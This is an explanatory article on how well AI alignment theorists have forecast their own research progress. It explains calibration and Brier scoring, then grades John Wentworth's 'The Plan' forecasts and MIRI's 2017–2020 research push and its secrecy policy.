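# How well theoretical AI alignment researchers have forecast the progress of their own agendas

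## What would it take to say that a researcher's forecasts are calibrated?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The difficulty starts before training, because someone first has to say what the intention is and how to measure it. In *Math for AI safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, Levine (2026) gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users. They leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform. Content that angers or misinforms people can then score well because it holds their attention.

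Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models, but some of it is theoretical. One branch of the theory, agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and world models are, with the aim of supporting alignment. An agent is roughly anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, and a world model is its internal picture of its surroundings. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone. Whether it brings a pizza or a bomb depends on its goal, but a drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map shows the customer's door in the middle of a motorway. Checking that such a machine is safe therefore requires some way of describing its goals and beliefs. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021), an account of his research priorities, lists questions of this sort that he thought nobody knew how to frame properly, including whether an E. coli bacterium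 is an agent, what kind of mathematical object human values are, and whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents and, if so, what their goals are.

One example of an answer in this field is a theorem that Levine recounts about programs that can read each other's source code. The programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate, although they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. This FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real computer can do. Critch later supplied a version with a limit on proof length, but Levine still lists how large the limit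 must be as an open problem. The theory-practice gap is the work needed to make a theoretical result function on real systems.

An agenda is a sustained research programme with a stated route from its questions to safer AI. Its milestones are the intermediate results that the researchers said they would reach along the way. Soares and Fallenstein wrote a theoretical agenda of this kind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) briefly assessed it, saying that there had been some progress, that some questions had proved quite hard, and that solving every formal problem on the list would still leave a gap to practice. Leike and colleagues were proposing a different, more practical direction, so they were not neutral judges. Their assessment covers how far the work had come and how useful it would be, but not whether Soares and Fallenstein had forecast any of this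 correctly, which is harder to settle.

### Four kinds of statement

Theorists talk about the future of their work in several ways, and only some of these allow a check. Here are four kinds of statement, each with an invented example:

- A probability with a date: "There is a 60% chance that we will have published a proof of our main theorem by the end of 2027."
- A dated deliverable without a probability: "We will release a tool that reads a neural network's goals in the first half of next year."
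- An undated expectation: "This theory should make neural networks far easier to interpret."
- A stopping rule: "If we have no algorithm that works on a small network by June 2028, we stop."

A dated forecast is any statement that something will happen by a given time, with or without a probability, so the forecasts about the proof and the tool both qualify. But only the forecast about the proof can be used to test calibration, because it came with a probability. The one about the tool will turn out true or false, but its wording doesn't show whether the speaker was 55% sure or 99% sure. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence but a poor one if they claimed 90%. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of old forecasts that reached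 ten years or more ahead and found that forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.

The hope about interpretability has a different problem. It can never be proven wrong, because it could always come true later. The stopping rule is more a commitment than a forecast. An outsider can check whether the algorithm existed by June 2028 and, if it did not, whether the group stopped. That is useful evidence about the group's candour, but it can't be used to score calibration.

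Besides a date and a probability, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are the conditions, fixed in advance, under which it counts as true or false. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check, and a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without first deciding how accurate "reliable" is. The invented tool for reading a network's goals raises the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether a toy network with a hundred neurons counts or the tool has to work on a commercial chatbot, and whether being right nine times out of ten is enough. Some precise forecasts still can't be checked because the information needed to settle them is private, as it would be if a group proved a theorem and kept it to itself.

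All this matters more under self-grading, when the people behind an agenda publish their own judgement of its progress against what they had said. Loose criteria leave them a lot of room in that judgement. Suppose June comes and there is no tool. The group may pivot, dropping tools for another line of work. Or it may reframe, continuing the same work but changing the standard for judging it, by explaining that the real aim is a better understanding of goals. Either may well be the right decision, but if the group never put its criteria on record, an outsider will struggle to tell a reframed miss from a hit.

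### Calibration and the Brier score

A researcher's forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the events the researcher calls 70% likely should happen. If fewer of them do, the researcher is overconfident, and if more do, underconfident.

Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so one forecast can be wrong without showing poor calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, illustrates this with two cases. If someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it turns out false, that does not by itself count against the rating. If someone gives 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is clearly wrong. Over a long run, a calibrated person's 70% forecasts are wrong about three times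 in ten, so a person whose 70% forecasts all came true would also be badly calibrated. A single failure is enough, however, to refute a forecast of 100%, and it is fairly damning for a forecast of 99%.

The Brier score turns a record of forecasts into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over N forecasts, where pᵢ is the probability stated for forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better: a perfect record scores 0, the worst possible record scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains this version, which is for yes-or-no events. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the errors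 for every class of outcome, rain and no rain alike, so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is double this one for a yes-or-no question.

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to game it. To see why his works, suppose a person believes that the chance of an event is q but writes down p. Their expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p equals q, so reporting more or less confidence than they have makes their expected score worse.

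The Brier score also depends on things other than calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's way of splitting it into three parts: the uncertainty of the events themselves, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 60% chance each, and four of them happen. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, and the credit is zero because every event got the same number. The total is 0.28, a little worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. A large calibration error of twenty percentage points therefore adds only 0.04 to the score.

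A person's forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day. Some subjects are also much easier to forecast than others, as Muehlhauser points out, so a theorist with a worse Brier score than a weather forecaster is not necessarily worse at forecasting.

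### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a researcher gives every forecast a 60% probability, and 40% of them come true. The true rate may be 60%, in which case the researcher is calibrated but was unlucky, or it may be 40%. Each success favors the first explanation by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure favors the second by the same factor. A success and a failure therefore cancel out, and each failure in excess of the number of successes multiplies the odds in favor of the second explanation by 1.5.

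| Forecasts stated at 60% | Came true | Surplus of failures | Support for a true rate of 40% over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | about 7.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | about 58 to 1 |

A ratio of 2.25 to 1 is weak evidence. A calibrated forecaster would get four or fewer right out of ten about one time in six. A reader who began 80% sure that the researcher was calibrated, with the 40% rate as the only alternative, should still be 64% sure after the ten results. After fifty results with the same proportion of hits, the reader should be about 6% sure.

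Weather forecasters can collect samples of fifty or more forecasts. In Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only 40% of the occasions given a probability between 60% and 79%, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. An alignment theorist who publishes one numerical forecast a year would need half a century to collect fifty.

Even the 58 to 1 figure is right only if the fifty forecasts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Forecasts within one agenda are far from independent. A group might forecast a definition of "goal", then a theorem that uses the definition, then an algorithm that relies on the theorem, then a successful test of the algorithm on a real network. If the definition is unworkable, all four forecasts will probably fail, and someone counting failures will count one mistake four times. In the same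 way, one good definition will probably be counted as four successes.

The forecasts are also linked in a subtler way, because one person made them all. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that people who are unsure of their own calibration should never treat any two events as independent. This holds even for quantities as unconnected as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, to use Dawid's examples. If a theorist is too optimistic by temperament, that optimism will bias every forecast.

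Statisticians have a formula for the damage. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of the n forecasts, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always stand or fall together. The variance of the share that comes true then grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, a relationship that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to people's ratings of AI models. In effect the n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

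n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this ceiling for repeated answers from an AI model. If ρ is 0.1, which is mild and only a guess, fifty forecasts are worth about 8.5 independent ones, and the 58 to 1 shrinks to roughly 2 to 1. This conversion is rough because the formula is about variance, not odds. If ρ is 0.2, both fifty and a thousand forecasts are worth fewer than five independent ones.

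Large forecasting studies also have this problem. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI models as forecasters, uses statistical tests that treat all questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this may lead to overconfidence about differences between models. It suggests that the variety of topics in its question set lessens the concern somewhat, but questions about a single agenda lack that variety.

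Spacing the forecasts out helps. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein 1982) reviews the theorems on when people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect to be calibrated. They should always expect it if they learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect it over a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. A researcher who makes a one-year forecast every December, and grades it before making the next, is therefore in something like the position of a weather forecaster. A researcher who publishes ten forecasts on the same afternoon, all due in a decade, gets no feedback between forecasts.

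### Success "in time"

Some of the most important forecasts in this field have the form "this will work before human-level AI". Such a forecast combines an estimate of how long the research will take with the forecaster's timelines, meaning their estimate of when AI will reach or pass human level in general.

For example, a researcher might think the work will take 5, 10 or 20 years, each with probability one third. The researcher might also see an 80% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived after 5 years, a 50% chance after 10 and a 20% chance after 20. If the length of the work and the arrival date of human-level AI are independent, the chance of finishing in time is the average of 80%, 50% and 20%, which is 50%. If an AI company then announces a surprising result and the researcher lowers the three chances to 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of finishing in time drops to 33%, even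 though the research is still on schedule.

Slow AI progress over a decade would also allow research that ran years over schedule to finish in time. The time the research needs and the time available for it may not be independent. Levine notes that AI systems already take part in mathematical proof and discovery, so faster AI progress might shorten both.

A joint forecast, that the research will succeed before AI arrives, is hard to score. It resolves only once, perhaps decades later, and if it fails because AI came first, the failure does not show whether the researcher misjudged the mathematics or the AI industry. Readers can check much more if the forecaster states the two parts separately. Wentworth first gave a joint forecast, "better than a 50/50 chance" of working in time. *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) also gives separate estimates of about 8 years for the research and 10 to 15 years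 for AI.

A researcher can estimate progress from the details of their own project (the inside view) or from how similar projects have gone (the outside view). The inside view is usually more optimistic because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than they do. If a researcher gives both estimates, anyone who grades them later should say which one they are grading.

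The statements to compare with events are those that researchers made after 2019 and earlier ones that somebody graded after 2019. A plan from 2017 therefore counts if its authors reported on it in 2020, but not if nobody went back to it.

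## What did John Wentworth's "The Plan" predict, and what happened?

John Wentworth (johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong) published *The Plan* in late 2021 and has reported on it every December since. The plan had two main steps. First, he would clear up what he called fundamental confusions about agency, including the questions about bacteria and neural networks listed earlier. Someone could then use that understanding to build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. Both steps had to be finished before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level in all areas, and he gave the plan a "better than a 50/50 chance" of meeting that deadline.

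Wentworth worked mostly on abstraction because he thought it was the bottleneck for everything else. To tell whether a neural network contains an agent or has a concept of human values, a researcher must pick out high-level things from low-level detail, and nobody had a reliable way to do that.

### Natural abstraction and natural latents

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help with prediction, so a human, an alien and a superintelligent AI would all end up using these quantities. An abstraction is natural in this sense if many different minds, trained or evolved in the same world, would come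 to use it.

It is still a hypothesis that the concept of "tree" or "human values" is natural in the same way as the energy of a gas. If it is true, a network trained on pictures should contain something that matches the human concept of a tree, and a researcher who knew what mathematical form to look for could find it.

Natural latents are an attempt by Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell to supply that form. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times and writes the results on two sheets, 1,000 on each. Call the sheets X₁ and X₂, and the coin's bias Λ. The bias is (very nearly) a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

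- Mediation: for someone who knows the bias, neither sheet gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either sheet alone is enough to work out the bias, in this case to within about three percentage points.

The result of the first flip is not a natural latent of the two sheets, because nobody could recover it from the second sheet.

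These conditions matter because they allow translation between minds. Suppose a second observer summarises the same sheets with their own variable, Γ, which satisfies mediation, so the two sheets are independent once Γ is known. Each sheet also determines Λ. If Λ could still vary once Γ is known, reading it off the first sheet would reveal something about the second, and the sheets would not be independent. So Γ must fix Λ. If Γ is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that Λ fixes Γ, and each observer can work out the other's variable from their own.

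This is the exact version of the argument, and real systems meet its conditions only approximately. The guarantee also applies only where a natural latent exists. *Natural Latents* (2025), a paper on the theory, adds that two agents would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. It describes the conditions as "a first step".

### The forecasts and their results

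The table lists the statements that come closest to being checkable. Due dates are calculated from the December in which Wentworth wrote each statement, except for the eight-year estimate, which is dated from 2021, when he made it privately.

| Stated | Forecast | Due | Score | His later words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The plan works before AGI, "better than a 50/50 chance" | When AGI arrives | Unresolved | 2024: "definitely below 50%" |
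| 2021 | Median of 10–15 years until AGI | 2031–2036 | Unresolved | 2024: either about 10 years or 2–3 years |
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | Mid-2022 | Missed | 2022: "basically didn't happen" |
| 2021 | The field gets a general roadmap and toolset in about 5 years | About the end of 2026 | Missed, barring a very late surprise | 2024: "largely given up on that hope" |
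| 2021 | Fallback: Wentworth himself at least has a workable paradigm | About the end of 2026 | Too vague | 2025: "We need to figure out the next foothold" |
| 2021, disclosed in 2022 | The plan takes about 8 years | End of 2029 | Unresolved | 2022: progress "basically in line" |
| 2021, disclosed in 2022 | About 3 of the 8 years go to the core theory | End of 2024, if the theory comes first | Too vague | 2025: natural latents are arguably the first core piece |
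| 2022 | 40% that the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | Missed, at less than even odds | None |
| 2022 | 20–30% on AGI in about 5 years | About the end of 2027 | Unresolved | 2024: either about 10 years or 2–3 years |
| 2024 | A likely AI winter within a year or so, if reasoning models are overhyped | About the end of 2025 | Missed, or void | None |

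None of the ten predictions has clearly come true, although six were not yet due in October 2026. Some of the failures reflect much worse on Wentworth's judgement than others.

### The algorithms

Wentworth's nearest deadline was for a tool, which he compared to a thermometer, that would extract the natural abstractions from a simulated environment or a trained network and present them in a standard form. He wrote that he would "expect/hope" to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, while he moved on to other things. He was clear about the deliverable and the date, but "expect/hope" makes it hard to know how confident he was.

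In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth reported that it hadn't happened. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and had made basically no progress. A more limited attempt on an image-generating network had worked "quite well". He later explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

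He attributed this mostly to how he had spent his time. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he called a mistake, and had spent many hours training newcomers and writing introductory arguments. He also said his theoretical work had gone considerably faster than expected and his practical work slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

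But the lost time may not have been the real obstacle. In the same update he said that theory was again his bottleneck, because an experiment takes him a couple of weeks at most and a round of theory takes far longer. At the end of 2024 he wrote that the biggest problem with his mathematics before natural latents had been that it handled approximation poorly. An algorithm for real networks has to handle approximation. If that diagnosis is right, he probably would not have built the thermometer even if there had been no conferences in the first half of 2022.

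In 2022, Wentworth planned to implement algorithms based on a new proof about Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, but he set no date. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he presented natural latents as the main progress. They worked for finite systems, tolerated approximation, and required only a probabilistic model, not a Bayes net.

Once the approximation problem seemed solved, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them. If the latents matched human concepts, a user could, for example, move one person's head and leave the rest of the picture looking natural. They tried the easiest and hackiest method at each step, reasoning that it might work and that even a failure would teach them something.

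The project did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". In 2023 he had written only that they would probably turn the work into a simple product "if and when" it succeeded, so its failure doesn't count as a missed forecast.

A reader then asked how this fitted with the image experiment that had gone so well in 2022. Wentworth answered that both had succeeded to about the same degree, but that the bar was now a lot higher. In 2022 it had been enough to move anything in the image in any natural way. So a similar result counted as a success in 2022 and as a failure in 2024. Wentworth raised the bar over time, although one might expect a researcher who grades his own work to lower it.

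The pair also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to build an engine that would make today's fluid simulators obsolete. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. They were by then working on another image-generator project, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports no result from it and no working thermometer.

### A paradigm for the field

In 2021, Wentworth thought alignment researchers did not yet know which questions to ask or which tools to use. He predicted that within about five years they would have a general roadmap and toolset, and that progress would then speed up. He called this forecast a "crucial load-bearing part" of his optimism. He based the five-year estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling about how close the ideas were.

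He sketched two ways this might happen. One was the thermometer, which would let researchers measure whether a network has a notion of a tree or of human values. The other was a set of selection theorems, results that explain why training and evolution tend to produce certain structures, such as separate modules. He added that his odds did not depend on these two routes alone.

By the end of 2022, Wentworth thought the paradigm was forming somewhat faster than he had expected. He and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had come to work on roughly the same problem from different directions, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He therefore gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would converge on "primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets", which was his only numerical forecast about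 the field.

He set no test for "primarily", which could mean half of the researchers, half of the papers or just the most common topic. He has not graded the forecast in any later edition of "The Plan". Still, it is hard to argue that the forecast came true. At the end of 2024, when the two years were up, he wrote that he had largely given up hope of a shift to a paradigm soon. Five days earlier, he had posted a "postmortem" on the field of AI alignment.

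Interpretability researchers also did not change their thinking as Wentworth expected. In 2022 he thought they would fairly quickly accept that their task was to map structures inside a network to structures in the world. In the comments on his 2024 report, an interpretability researcher wrote that checking whether an AI would kill people was far too advanced for the field's current stage. Wentworth replied that this was the problem, because the field was asking questions about the inside of the network, and these were far from the questions it needed to ask.

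Wentworth's 40% was not a bad forecast, because he thought the convergence more likely to fail than to happen. It adds (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 to a Brier score, whereas a forecast of 50% would have added 0.25. But it is the only numerical probability on the list that has come due, since the conditional winter forecast was given only as "likely", and one result is almost no evidence about his calibration.

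The five-year forecast mattered more to the plan, but it had no probability attached, so a miss can't be scored in the same way. It comes due around the end of 2026. The best reason to count it as missed already is that Wentworth withdrew it two years before then.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, were founding a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Sequent plans to back a portfolio of research bets that it considers short of resources. People with an agreed roadmap would have less reason to spread their bets, so this is some outside evidence that the field lacks one. The evidence is weak, since founders of a new organisation have an incentive to say that existing efforts fall short, and mature fields also pursue several approaches.

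### The fallback

Wentworth immediately qualified the five-year forecast. He wrote that, at the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, and that whether anyone else would join him was "a more open question". This weaker forecast should be scored separately because it doesn't depend on other people's choices.

The case for counting it as met rests on natural latents, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes as a "major foothold" and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell also have the Telephone Theorem, which says that information that travels a long way through a system must be approximately conserved, as the energy of a gas is. And they can now list fairly specific open problems:

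- Why do engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram?
- Natural latents show which information has to be passed on, but what is the natural way to represent it?
- How can one derive high-level laws, such as the gas laws, efficiently from low-level behaviour?
- How can one generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level description?

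In 2021 Wentworth defined the lack of a paradigm partly as not knowing what questions to ask, so a list like this is progress by his own standard.

But all four problems belong to what he calls the territory-first side, the search for abstractions in physical systems. Reading an AI's goals would require the mind-first side, the study of how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network, which he describes as "wide open". Even some basic questions about natural latents were open in 2025, when Wentworth offered $500 bounties for mathematical problems about them.

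He had also given a stricter test in 2021, which was that the new paradigm would let researchers investigate key questions by experiment, with methods that generalise, and use the results to improve the theory. At the end of 2024 he wrote that this "empirical feedback engine" was not really up and running, and a year later he was looking for the next foothold. The fallback had therefore not met this test by the end of 2025. If a roadmap and some tools are enough, it might generously be counted as half right. He did not say which test should decide, so the fallback is too vague to score.

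An outsider would find it hard to judge in any case. Someone who began working with Wentworth full time in January 2026 reported that he had many ideas he had never properly explained or written down, and planned to write them up. Wentworth's next annual report would normally appear in December 2026, just as the forecast falls due.

### The eight-year estimate

In 2022 Wentworth revealed that a year earlier he had privately estimated the plan would take about eight years, with three for the core concepts of agent foundations and five for crossing the theory-practice gap. This was his inside view, while he said "better than 50/50" had been an outside view that allowed for the planning fallacy and nasty surprises. He thought progress was on or slightly ahead of the eight-year schedule, which left seven years.

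Wentworth's eight-year total runs from 2021 to 2029, so it can't be judged yet. The three years of theory would have ended in 2024 if they had come first, but he expected theory and practice to be mixed, with theory "somewhat more front-loaded", so there is no firm date for the theory. Half of the eight years had passed by the end of 2025, when he described natural latents as arguably the first core mathematical piece of the future theory. That is late if most of the theory was expected in the first half of the period.

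Wentworth's original roadmap put abstraction first, then selection theorems, which he expected to take him most of the way to his goal. In 2023 he recast the selection theorems as a parallel line of work, best pursued through singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a network's error landscape affects learning. Other researchers were already working on that. Four years after the roadmap, he was still working mainly on abstraction.

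None of the three later editions mentions the eight years. The 2023 edition gives no odds for the plan and no dated milestones. Its main promise is a hoped-for "grand theorem" that certain structures inside a trained or evolved system tend to match the natural abstractions in its environment. At the end of 2024, Wentworth instead said that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He thought this plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He also said that their results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

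It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from slow research. Asked in 2024 whether the theory-practice gap had proved harder since 2022 than he expected, Wentworth said it had been "pretty on-par". The extra productivity may therefore mostly replace the help that a field with a shared paradigm would have given.

It is also somewhat unclear what would count as success, because Wentworth's target changed. In 2021 it was an AI that learns human values. By 2022 he wanted to test which targets an AI's internal concepts can express, and human values were only one candidate. By 2023 the plan's second step was to find a suitable target among those concepts and "retarget the search", which means rewriting the goal of whatever general problem-solving process the AI contains. Wentworth regards a plan as a prediction of one likely route, so he would not see these changes as breaches. But anyone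 resolving the original 50/50 forecast will have to decide whether success with a different target counts.

### The rule for changing strategy

Wentworth also said that if AGI were only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop trying to understand the foundations and "slap something together" from whatever he knew by then. He expected this to take under a year and added the rest of the time as a margin. He repeated the rule in 2023. In 2025 he wrote only that he and Lorell mostly planned to stay with foundational work "until very late in the game".

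The rule came close to applying at the end of 2024. Wentworth then saw two possible futures. If reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, could soon improve themselves without human help, he thought that point was two to three years away. If not, he thought AGI would need another breakthrough as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and about ten years seemed reasonable to him. His median guess was that the excitement about reasoning models was overblown, although he wasn't very confident.

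On the shorter timeline, the deadline falls between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and he would have needed to change strategy by mid-2026 at the latest. He thought the longer timeline more likely, so this does not show that he broke his rule. The rule depends on what he believes about AGI, and the 2025 edition gives no timelines. A reader asked for them in the comments.

Alongside his longer timeline, Wentworth made one short-range forecast: if the models were overhyped, another AI winter (a collapse of interest and investment) was likely within a year or so. No winter came in 2025, so either the models were not overhyped or the forecast failed. Wentworth has not said which he believes.

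### Why the odds fell below 50%

Shorter timelines alone can lower the odds of success, so Wentworth's drop from "better than 50/50" to "definitely below 50%" need not be an admission that the research had gone badly. A simple calculation illustrates how large that effect can be, though it is not a reconstruction of how Wentworth reached his numbers.

This calculation assumes that the plan is certain to work if it gets enough time, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. If the median wait is m years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). For 2021, Wentworth's private estimate was eight years of research, and the middle of his range for AGI was 12.5 years. This gives a 2^(−8/12.5), or 64%, chance of finishing in time.

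At the end of 2024, three years after "The Plan", five years of work remain if the research has kept to schedule. If Wentworth's two futures are equally likely, with median waits of 10 years and 2.5 years, the chance of finishing before the wait ends is 71% in the slower future and 25% in the faster one, for an average of 48%.

| Assumptions | Research still needed | Median wait for AGI | Chance of finishing in time |
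|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 8 years | 12.5 years | 64% |
| End of 2024, research on schedule, old timelines | 5 years | 12.5 years | 76% |
| End of 2024, research on schedule, new timelines | 5 years | 10 or 2.5 years, equally likely | 48% |
| End of 2024, research three times slower, new timelines | 15 years | 10 or 2.5 years, equally likely | 18% |

With research on schedule, the odds would have risen to 76% under the old timelines. The change in timelines alone lowers them to 48%, so the odds could fall below 50% even if research were going exactly as planned. But this result depends on giving the faster and slower futures equal weight. If the slower future gets more than about 55% of the weight, the odds stay above 50%, and Wentworth did think that future more likely.

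He also explained the drop differently. He wrote that much of his earlier optimism had come from hoping for a paradigm for the whole field, and that his probability had gone down "accordingly" as he lost that hope. The last row of the table shows how much such a loss could matter. He estimated that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive, and the row uses the lower figure as a crude reason to triple the five years that remained. The odds then fall to 18%, compared with 48% from the change in timelines alone.

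## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect of its 2017 research push, and how did it report the result?

Wentworth published dates and some odds, so outsiders can check at least part of what he expected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, gave them much less to check. It said openly in 2020 that its biggest research effort had largely failed, but its main public account of that effort had given no dates or odds for the research.

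MIRI had changed course before 2017, according to its January 2024 strategy update. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, including the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein that Leike and colleagues later assessed. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering, although MIRI (2017) said it would also keep working on agent foundations.

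### What MIRI hoped for in 2018

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, described the new directions in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), a post he put together with colleagues. He called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten he had only muddled thoughts about why infinity plus eight is still infinity, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that anyone could learn. Soares believed that notions like "optimization", or "aiming" a powerful AI at a task, were still muddled.

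The most ambitious of the new directions was a search for a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps to reduce errors. The replacement had to be about as widely usable and produce systems that people could understand and steer, but it didn't have to be faster or cheaper. MIRI's researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could inspect directly, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet implemented in code.

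Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would clear up enough confusion, and pass its understanding on to the people who needed it, before anyone built AGI. Some of his colleagues hoped the work might eventually open a way to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems, and none of them expected the work "to die soon". But Soares gave no date or probability for any research result, and "very possible" could mean 20% or 70%.

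The remark about the research not dying soon is the closest the post comes to a checkable forecast. Two years later MIRI's leaders stopped making this work their main effort, so a strict grader might call the forecast a miss. But Soares didn't define "soon", and some of the staff continued the work after that.

MIRI probably had something like milestones. Soares wrote that many people there had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. He didn't list the feats, so outsiders couldn't later count how many MIRI had achieved.

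MIRI was willing to publish numbers for hiring. It had set a goal of ten new research staff for 2018 and 2019, and its *2018 in review* (2019) revised this to six to eight as the most likely result. Hiring is easier to forecast than a new theory of optimization, but MIRI could also have given a rough number with a range for its research.

### The case for secrecy

In the same 2018 post, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

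Soares worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it was very hard to know in advance whether it would. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of mathematics that is safe to publish. It gives an upper and a lower bound for each calculation, where ordinary computer arithmetic gives one rounded number, so it shows how large the error could be but doesn't make anything faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which can't identify cats in photographs but was central to how researchers developed the machine learning that can. An insight from MIRI might resemble either one, and it could take a long time to find out which.

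Soares also thought that openness was slowing his researchers down. They reported shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. These are only self-reports, but such an effect would matter a lot to a group that depends on unusual ideas. He also doubted that outsiders would lose much, because he thought MIRI's research at the time was at best comparable to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism. Those notes ran to hundreds of pages, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the work in them in a few lines of mathematics.

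These are serious reasons, especially the first. A researcher who believes that AGI could cause a catastrophe has good cause to hold back results that might bring it closer. Soares acknowledged that the policy had substantial drawbacks. He expected that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less feedback from outside scientists, and would leave donors less able to tell whether its work was worth supporting. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

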